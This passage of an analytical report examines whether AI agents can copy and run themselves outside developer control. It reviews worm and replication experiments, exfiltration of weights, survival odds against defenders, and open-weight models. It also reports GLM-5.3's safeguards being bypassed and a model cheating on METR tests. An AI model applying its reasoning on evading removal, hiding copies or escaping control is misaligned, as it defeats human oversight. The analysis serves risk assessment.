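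The Toronto worm had to find its own targets. Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows. They started the worm on one attacking machine, gave it no information about the network, and left it alone for seven days. Across 15 runs, the worm correctly identified a weakness on an average of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and left a running copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in each run averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

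Guan and colleagues state that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of machines on which the worm had already found a weakness. The Hacker News (2026) similarly describes it as about three-quarters of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from badly written code rather than a bad plan. The worm spread anyway because other copies kept returning to the machines where earlier attempts had failed. Failed attempts only delayed the worm, since Guan and colleagues had installed no defensive software and nobody was monitoring the network. Each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, so the worm took about five days to reach half the machines. That is slow compared with ordinary worms, and would have given a security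 team several days to notice.

The researchers counted the worm's copies by independently checking each machine for a running copy. They could not rely on the worm's logs because it had changed its own code several times after failed attempts.

### The hardware behind the copies

Guan and colleagues designed a worm that installs the language model it depends on on captured machines with strong enough graphics processors, so nobody outside the network can cut it off from the model by closing an account. Copies on weaker machines send their requests to one of these machines and switch to another if it goes down.

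In the main runs, however, the worm did not have to keep a model running on captured hardware. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several test networks at once, so they supplied all the inference from a shared pool. They tested that step separately, using captured machines with their own graphics processors, and the worm installed its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The evidence for spreading over a week and the evidence for using captured hardware therefore come from different experiments, and the researchers did not test whether captured machines could have supplied all the inference for the full seven days.

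The Toronto model used a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few machines on an ordinary network have. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a model could run without one. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and spread a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes.

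*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), adds that the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes and that each box had 4 gigabytes of memory. The demonstration shows that a collection of very cheap devices can run a fairly capable model slowly, but not that an agent could set up the arrangement, which is much more complicated than installing a model on one machine.

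### Unfamiliar devices and notes from earlier attempts

In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether agents could install models, and they report that an agent running on a 9-billion-parameter model got inference working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to 量子位, the agent used Qwen3.5-9B and was installing another small model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, on machines that ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a gaming computer. These machines have different processors, drivers and operating systems, so instructions that work on one often fail on another. Whoever writes an ordinary worm has to prepare for every type of device in advance, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

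The small agent was unreliable, though. 量子位 gives its initial success rate as 45%, which suggests that the count of eight hardware types includes some on which it often failed. The researchers also let agents learn from their predecessors. If an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the old one's error logs, debugging notes and list of strategies already tried. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, depending on the generation, without any change to the model's weights.

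The researchers also let the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. According to 量子位, this made no difference, because the small model couldn't identify what it needed help with.

The formula for pass@10 treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but an agent that inherits good notes has a better chance on its fifth attempt than on its first. Ten attempts with notes could therefore achieve more than the single-attempt rate suggests. The agent only gets this benefit if, after failing, it still has access to the machine and somewhere to keep the notes.

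Zhou and Freeman tested the full sequence with GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The agent had to find other devices on a closed-off network of eight emulated Android devices, get onto them, install a model, check that it worked and start the next generation. Saxton and 量子位 both report that it reached all eight devices in four of five runs. 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the remaining run.

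GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1-8B rather than a copy of itself. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 has around 744 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 372 gigabytes, almost a hundred times the memory of one TV box, so it must have been running on much larger hardware. If somebody had switched GLM-5.2 off, the spread would presumably have stopped unless Llama 3.1-8B could take over, and the smaller open-weight models in the study did not complete the full sequence reliably.

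Saxton reports that the researchers also let anyone access the devices remotely without a login check, and that they describe their results as an upper bound for this reason. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the simplified tests left out some security steps. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging the gap: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

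### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026. They think small models that spread by copying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards, although such a population might take days to double. With a model of that size, the installed copy could do the next installation itself instead of depending on a large model running elsewhere.

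The Palisade results make the forecast plausible. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but its successor with the same number of parameters produced one in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which falls under Zhou and Freeman's limit, succeeded in 33% of runs and completed the chain from Canada to India. If succeeding at least once is the standard, a small model had already done the whole sequence in May. GLM-5.2's result was much harder to achieve because the agent had to succeed on device after device within a single run.

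A 27-billion-parameter model that matched GLM-5.2 would still be too large for one TV box. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 13.5 gigabytes, so it would have to run across at least four boxes, and in practice more. Models that fit easily on one cheap device are much weaker. Saxton tried a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It wrote faster than he could read and followed simple rules, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The 4-billion-parameter version did not fit in the available memory.

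The forecast also concerns unlocked devices in a test, so it would come true if a small model passed the same simplified evaluation, even if that model could not get into any properly secured device. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate from past improvement, which has been fast, but going from doing a task occasionally to doing it eight times in a row may take longer than learning to do it occasionally did.

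### Easy targets and a rising trend

Several security experts thought the Palisade results were weak evidence about real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". O'Reilly sees value in the research but expects the outcome would look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

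Another objection is that moving a model's hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention, as experts point out in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. He worries more about attackers who use AI than about AI that roams the internet.

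The researchers concede most of this. Air and colleagues write that each of their targets had a single, simple flaw and no defensive layers, and that real web applications rarely keep login details where their agents found them. They also think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. They did not test this step. Guan and colleagues gave every machine on their network at least one flaw and let every machine reach every other, which they call a worst case.

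Air and colleagues reply that the trend matters more than the current level. Within a year, success rates on their test rose from 6% to 81% in one model family and from 0% to 33% in the other. Capable models are also getting smaller and more servers have graphics processors, so the number of suitable machines is growing. They doubt that the traffic would stand out everywhere, since companies that work with AI move large model files all the time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, which is faster than most security teams respond.

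The trend in these success rates is a weak answer to O'Reilly. Opus 4 already took control of the Palisade server in every run, so the test could not show whether later models were better at breaking in. The rates rose because the agents became better at installing a model once they were inside. Even a 100% success rate would not have shown that any agent could get past a monitored company's defences.

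Other evidence suggests that agents are getting better at this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build working attacks on software from beginning to end without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced its Mythos Preview model as the first with that ability and had restricted access to it. Simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse in between 64% and 100% of attempts in simulated tests. The Toronto worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws had become public only after its model's training, because the researchers had given it access to the published notices. And the agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was attacking a real company. These results make it harder to believe that ordinary defences will keep agents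 out for long, but none involved an agent getting past active defenders and then leaving a copy of a model behind.

O'Reilly's objection about soft targets weakens the case for agents that spread from victim to victim much more than the case for an agent that quietly installs one model where it already has access. An agent that already holds its employer's cloud credentials doesn't need to break into anything. The more relevant figure for such an agent is how often it can leave a working model on a server it controls, and Opus 4.6 did this on 29 of 35 servers. With the usual tools and a well-connected machine, a current agent would probably do better.

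In the table, "assumed" means that the researchers supplied the condition, and "skipped" means that the experiment did not examine it.

| Condition | Palisade's servers | The Toronto worm | Anthropic's emulated devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model to run | Assumed: open weights were on the starting machine | Assumed: an open-weight model, served from the researchers' own hardware in the main runs | Assumed: a small model to install, with GLM-5.2 running elsewhere |
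| Machines and money | Partly tested: agents had to break in, but to a named, weak server with suitable processors | Partly tested: the worm had to find and enter machines, all of them vulnerable | Partly tested: the agent had to find devices, but they were unlocked |
| Installation | Tested | Tested with purpose-built copying tools; model set-up tested separately | Tested |
| Upkeep | Skipped: runs ended soon after the copy replied | Partly tested: the worm ran for seven days, but on inference that the researchers maintained | Skipped |
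| Survival against removal | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| An attempt takes place | Assumed: the prompt ordered it | Assumed: people built and launched the worm | Assumed: people started the first copy |

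## How errors add up over a long run

An agent that can install a model may still make too many mistakes to keep it running. If it handles each problem correctly 90% of the time, it will get through ten in a row only about 35% of the time, and it may face more than ten in a week. The end-to-end experiments of 2026 don't show whether such errors rule out self-deployment, because they hardly tested upkeep.

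### Three copies in a row

In the Palisade test, Qwen3.5-122B had success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at the first, second and third servers. With one attempt at each, the chance of completing all three hops is

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. These rates exclude refusals, which also break a chain. Air and colleagues report that the agent refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third server. If refusals count as failures at every hop, the chance falls to about one in 11,000.

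The 9% success rate at the second server is the product of the success rates of six stages, each measured only among the runs that reached it. The agent took control of the server in 94% of runs and started the helper agent meant to do the installation in 53%. The helper found the model files 86% of the time, moved them 45% of the time, started the serving software 64% of the time and got a reply 71% of the time. No stage had a success rate below 45%, yet about nine runs in ten failed. If all six stages had succeeded 90% of the time, the overall rate would have been 53%.

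### Retries and the reproduction number

An agent that fails once can often try again. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, six independent attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. With six attempts at every hop, the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

A population of copies grows, on average, when its reproduction number is above 1. This number is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of attempts each copy makes on different machines before somebody removes it, and *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. At a 19% success rate, five attempts per copy give 0.95 and six give 1.14, so growth starts at six attempts. At 6%, it starts at 17. Even with six attempts at 19%, a line that starts from a single copy dies out nearly three times in four, usually because too few of the early attempts succeed.

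An agent would probably have time for this many attempts. At 30 to 60 minutes per replication, six attempts would take three to six hours and 17 would take at most 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a report by the security company Mandiant in which the median time for a company to detect an intruder was 10 days. But an agent that keeps failing might attract attention sooner than a careful human intruder.

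Two assumptions in this reply favour the agent. The first is that its failures are independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a counterexample from GPT-5, which METR ran six times on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once on 98%.

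Retries don't help with a kind of problem the agent never solves. Moving to another machine helps if the first machine caused the difficulty, but a copy with a missing file or faulty instructions carries the same fault to every machine. Some failures in the 2026 experiments could be overcome. The Toronto worm got onto machines where earlier attempts had failed, and Anthropic's agents did better with notes from their predecessors.

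The other assumption is that a copy gets to finish its attempts. Suppose instead that it keeps trying until somebody removes it, that a fraction *d* of its failures leads to removal, and that its successes go unnoticed. The average number of new copies it makes is then

*R* = *p* / ((1 − *p*) × *d*).

At a success rate of 19%, *R* is above one only if fewer than 23% of failures lead to removal. The table applies these calculations to several success rates from the Palisade test. The last column assumes an unlimited supply of suitable machines.

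| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in six | Attempts per copy needed for growth | Growth stops if this share of failures leads to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 31% | 17 | 6% |
| 9% | 43% | 12 | 10% |
| 19% | 72% | 6 | 23% |
| 33% | 91% | 4 | 50% |
| 81% | Over 99% | 2 | Never: *R* is about 4 even if every failure leads to removal |

At the low rates, a moderately attentive defender could stop the spread by reacting to failed attempts. At 81%, the defender would also have to notice successful ones. Opus 4.6 reached that rate on an easy target and installed a weaker model than itself, so its copies would not have performed as well. But the calculation suggests that better agents make fewer of the mistakes that now help people catch them.

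### Time horizons

A copy that stays on one machine doesn't need successors, but it has to cope with whatever goes wrong there. Researchers often judge how well agents manage longer work by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may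 finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for the main results, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By METR's usual standard, a working week would mean a 50% horizon of around 40 hours.

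Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. If GPT-6 Astra had a gap as wide, its 80% horizon would be a little under four hours. The true figure may be higher, because Opus 4.5's gap was unusually wide. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

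METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) derives the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon, *h*, using the formula *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A small error in β can therefore change the 80% horizon a good deal.

Cheating makes the longest horizons harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The lower figure is the better guide to whether an agent could keep its own deployment running,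 because an agent can't repair a crashed server by finding a hidden answer.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to get from a 50% horizon to other success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early data fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, counted in human time. The probability of completing a task of length *T* is then

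*P*(*T*) = 2^(−*T*/*h*),

where *h* is again the 50% horizon. Success halves with every additional *h* of work, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life. One reason to expect this, according to Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task consists of many steps and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt.

The longest horizon that METR considered reliable with the tasks it had in May 2026 was 16 hours. A 40-hour task is two and a half times as long, so an agent with that horizon would complete it with probability 2^(−2.5), or about 18%. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would have to keep to tasks of about 14 minutes. These numbers are strong evidence that agents are unreliable, but horizons are growing fast. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 16-hour horizon will grow to about 160 hours within a year, and under the same model the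 agent would have an 84% chance of finishing the 40-hour task.

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, which can be written as

*P*(*T*) = 2^(−(*T*/*h*)^*k*).

Setting *k* to 1 gives Ord's original model. A *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

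With a 16-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6, the agent completes the 40-hour task about 30% of the time instead of 18%. But the longest task it can complete with 99% reliability falls from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. Such an agent does better on long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. Hamilton argues that even the best systems make some random errors on easy tasks, and that METR's curve understates these errors because it pushes the error rate towards zero.

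The evidence doesn't show which curve is right for very short tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters for upkeep, which seems to consist largely of short tasks.

### One long task or many small repairs

A copy doesn't need a 168-hour horizon to last a week, because a horizon measures hours of human work, and a server needs very little human work when nothing is wrong. The engineer at the small firm slept through her server's Sunday-night crash because a script restarted it.

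METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Clearing a full disk or renewing a password is a short task, like each of the maths problems. Moving a model to an unfamiliar machine can become a long debugging task.

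Suppose a week of upkeep consists of 14 repairs that would each take a person 15 minutes, and the agent has a 16-hour horizon. The table gives the chance that the copy is still running at the end of the week if any failed repair shuts it down permanently.

| How the work is organised | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One task of three and a half hours | 86% | 76% |
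| 14 separate repairs, one attempt at each | 86% | 45% |
| 14 separate repairs, two independent attempts at each | Over 99% | 96% |

If the failure rate falls during a run, dividing the work makes success less likely, because the agent goes through the risky opening minutes 14 times. The essay *On economics of A(S)I agents* similarly argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts at the high initial failure rate.

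That conclusion depends on why the failure rate falls. Agents may become more reliable as they get to know a task, in which case a fresh start would lose that gain. But the rate would also appear to fall if some tasks were too hard for the agent, because it would fail those early and the tasks still in progress later would mostly be ones it could do. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, which suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the pattern. To that extent, a fresh start does no harm, but a second attempt at the same repair helps less than the table implies.

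Even so, retrying matters more in this example than the choice of curve. An agent doesn't need 99% reliability on each repair if it can notice a failure, undo it and try again. Upkeep suits this unusually well because the agent can send the model a test message and see whether it replies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that training has improved agents most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

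An agent may be unable to recover from some errors, such as deleting the only copy of the weights or losing the key to its server. If the model crashes, the agent that runs on it can't diagnose the fault, so it must have set up something else before the crash, such as a restart script or a second copy on another machine. Setting these up is ordinary engineering.

### What goes wrong in long unattended work

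There is little public evidence on agents that run a live service for days without help. Studies of office and research work give some idea of where unsupervised agents fail, but a rogue copy would face different standards.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

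In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in an earlier round the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. One error occurred in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then mistook the missing answers for a key finding about what the models could do. An agent that misread a fault in its own server in this way could spend days repairing the wrong thing.

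In other respects, Epoch's standard is much too high for this purpose. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 low marks for a cluttered chart, but a copy that keeps itself running doesn't need good graphic design. They also found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Epoch had already removed one basic charting task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

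Small errors add up quickly when every part of a job has to be right. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on projects with thousands of messy files and a checklist of requirements for each. Claude Fable 5 met the most requirements, but it met all of them on only 3% of the projects. If a project had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 about 3% of the time. An agent can make more mistakes in upkeep, since a copy can keep running with untidy logs and a badly chosen memory setting.

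The ORGWorld benchmark comes closer to continuous operation. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

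If one failed day were enough to end a run, even Fable 5.2 would get through seven consecutive days only about 8% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for self-deployment, because an agent can fail a simulated workday without breaking anything, and a rogue copy has no office rules to follow. The large differences between models are more informative, because they make the best closed model's success weak evidence that a copy running on whatever weights an agent could obtain would also succeed.

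These results make it unlikely that a current agent could manage a complicated operation for months without serious mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that a single copy couldn't last a week, because the agent would mainly have to keep one program responding, which it can check at any time.

### Errors that stop a copy and errors that expose it

Most mistakes that would matter to an agent's employer are harmless to a self-deployed copy. The serious ones either stop it from running or draw somebody's attention to it. For example, a wrong memory setting may crash the model overnight without anyone noticing, and repeated failed logins may alert the security team even though the model keeps running. An agent in METR's 2023 tests got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support desk, which in a real deployment could have led a person to look at the account.

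Retries and spare copies protect against breakdowns but can increase the risk of exposure. Each retry creates more activity that somebody could notice, and each spare copy uses another machine with another owner. Suppose that in any week a copy has a 50% chance of breaking down for good and a 5% chance of giving itself away, and that defenders who find one copy can remove them all. A single copy then survives the week about 48% of the time. With four copies, the chance that at least one is still running and none has been found is 76%. With 20 copies it is only 36%, because it is almost impossible for all 20 to break down but likely that defenders will find at least one.

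The result depends on the assumption that finding one copy lets defenders remove them all. If they could remove only the copy they found, an agent with 20 copies would be much safer than one with four. Air and colleagues point out that their agents set up each copy somewhat differently, which would make it harder to use one copy to find the rest.

The 2026 experiments provide some evidence about the first kind of error, because they recorded how often agents failed to produce a working copy. They provide almost no evidence about the second kind, because nobody was defending the targets and an agent could fail often and conspicuously without being stopped.

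## Access to a model that can be run

An agent that could keep a server running for months would still need a model to run on it. The end-to-end experiments of 2026 provide little evidence about whether agents can obtain one, because the researchers supplied the models. The work required to get a model depends on which of the four routes the agent takes.

### Copying a closed model out of its developer's systems

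An agent that can open a model's weights and send data to the internet needs no special skill to copy them. A developer can protect the weights by making them hard to open and slow to send.

A byte is eight bits, so the time needed to send a file is

seconds = 8 × gigabytes ÷ gigabits per second.

A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 122 gigabytes. Sending it at one gigabit a second takes about 16 minutes, and sending a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours. If size were the only obstacle, a security team would have a few hours at most to notice the transfer and stop it.

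The developer can gain much more time by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. This need not disrupt ordinary business, because these machines mostly send text. A 500-token reply is about two kilobytes, so a cluster sending 1,000 a second needs only 16 megabits per second of outgoing capacity. A terabyte of weights is as much data as 500 million such replies.

| Outgoing limit | 122 gigabytes | One terabyte |
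|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.7 hours | 22 hours |
| 16 megabits a second | 17 hours | 5.8 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 11 days | 93 days |

These times assume that the transfer uses the whole allowance, which would crowd out replies to customers and lead to complaints. With a tenth of the 16-megabit allowance, a terabyte would take 58 days. A compressed copy of the weights would take less time, though. A limit also protects only the machines on which the developer enforces it.

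In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Wiblin says that at Anthropic and OpenAI two users must approve any access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May 2026 he was not sure whether it had introduced one. As far as he knew, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no such protection. This is a podcast host's account rather than the companies' own, and it doesn't cover limits on outgoing data.

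Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights makes coding skill much less useful. An agent with full control of one employee's account would still have to persuade or deceive a second person. But the rule has a gap, because the servers that answer customers must have the weights loaded. To reach those servers, an agent would have to break into a company that expects such attempts. The models tested in RepliBench struggled with realistic defences around weights in early 2025, but agents have become so much better at hacking since then that this result is no longer very reassuring.

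An agent that got the file out would also need hardware to run it on. Just holding a terabyte of weights takes 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory. The agent might also have to write its own serving code. These obstacles make this route the hardest of the four.

### Downloading an open-weight model

None of these protections applies to a model whose developer publishes the weights. The Hugging Face model card for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* lists the serving programs that support the model and gives instructions for running it locally. An agent can follow those instructions just as the engineer at the small firm did.

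A developer loses control of an open-weight model when it releases the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after a release, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems, and that the developer can't withdraw the model.

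Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. That figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also acknowledges that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

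AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests AI models, similarly rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six.

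For self-deployment, whether open models are already good enough matters more than how far they trail closed ones. Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of its runs in the Palisade test, and GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking. But the Palisade agents had more trouble with installation than with breaking in, so GLM-5.2's overall ability may be a better guide than its hacking skill. That ability is closer to GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2 was released between GPT-5.1, which never left a working copy, and GPT-5.4, which did so in 33% of runs. However, GLM-5.2 later installed a small model on all eight of Anthropic's emulated devices in four of five runs, so an open-weight model that can install a model on easy targets has been available since June. If the gap stays between four and eight months, open models will match today's best closed ones between April and August 2027, well before the end of 2028.

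### What testers found about GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, was an early test of this. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

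The table gives three comparisons with closed models. The CyberGym score comes from Axios. The others come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which reports on tests by Anthropic and by Irregular, a company that studies AI security.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known security flaws | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5 scored lower |
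| Anthropic: attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Irregular: multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

GLM-5.3 had caught up or nearly caught up on single tasks, but it was far behind on long chains of steps. AISI had found a milder version of this pattern with GLM-5.2. The evidence is not strong, because Irregular gave the two models different scenarios and AISI used only a few simulated networks. If the pattern is real, scores on single hacking tasks make open models look closer to self-deployment than they are, because self-deployment is a long chain of steps.

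Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in portraying an open rival as dangerous. CAISI has no such commercial interest, and it also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a somewhat larger gap using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

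Testers also found few restraints on the model. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. According to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In the Palisade test, by contrast, GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so refusals lowered some closed models' results more than lack of skill did. An agent built on GLM-5.3 would lose few runs to refusals. Irregular also caught the model reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to, so tests that check only the final answer may overstate its skill.

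### Weaker copies against stronger defenders

One reply is that an open-weight copy would be weaker than the models defenders use. Anthropic relied on this advantage when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Once defenders repair a flaw, a self-deploying agent can't use it to get onto a machine.

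The advantage is smaller than the gap between the models suggests, because users remain exposed to a flaw until they receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders don't always have the better model, either. When the agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The agent was probably running on the stronger model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom the article also quotes, thinks this is overstated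 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

The reply is strongest when a copy has to break into a well-run network or survive a search by people with better tools. It is much weaker for a single copy on a rented server or on a machine whose owner rarely looks at it, since that copy only has to install and maintain itself, which doesn't require outperforming any defender's model.

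The size of an available model may be a bigger obstacle than its quality. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of a 320-billion-parameter model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 160 gigabytes. Running the model takes additional memory, so it would need at least three 80-gigabyte graphics processors. An agent can download the weights for free, but it can't run the model on an ordinary server.

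### Moving only the harness

An agent that buys its inference over the internet doesn't need such hardware. Some writers on AI safety call an agent that spreads this way a "personality self-replicator". RepliBench covered this kind of replication in 2025, but the name dates from early 2026, when many people began to use OpenClaw, a free harness that runs on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent's character, goals and memories are in a few text files, and the rest of the software is public. The files total about 50 kilobytes, while a terabyte of weights is 20 million times as large.

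Suppose a woman asks her agent to set up a second copy of itself on a cloud server and goes to bed. The agent uses her login to create the server, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files across and starts the program. In the morning she has two agents with the same character and goals, both sending requests to the same company's model. She authorised all of this, but the agent would have had to carry out the same steps to copy itself without her permission.

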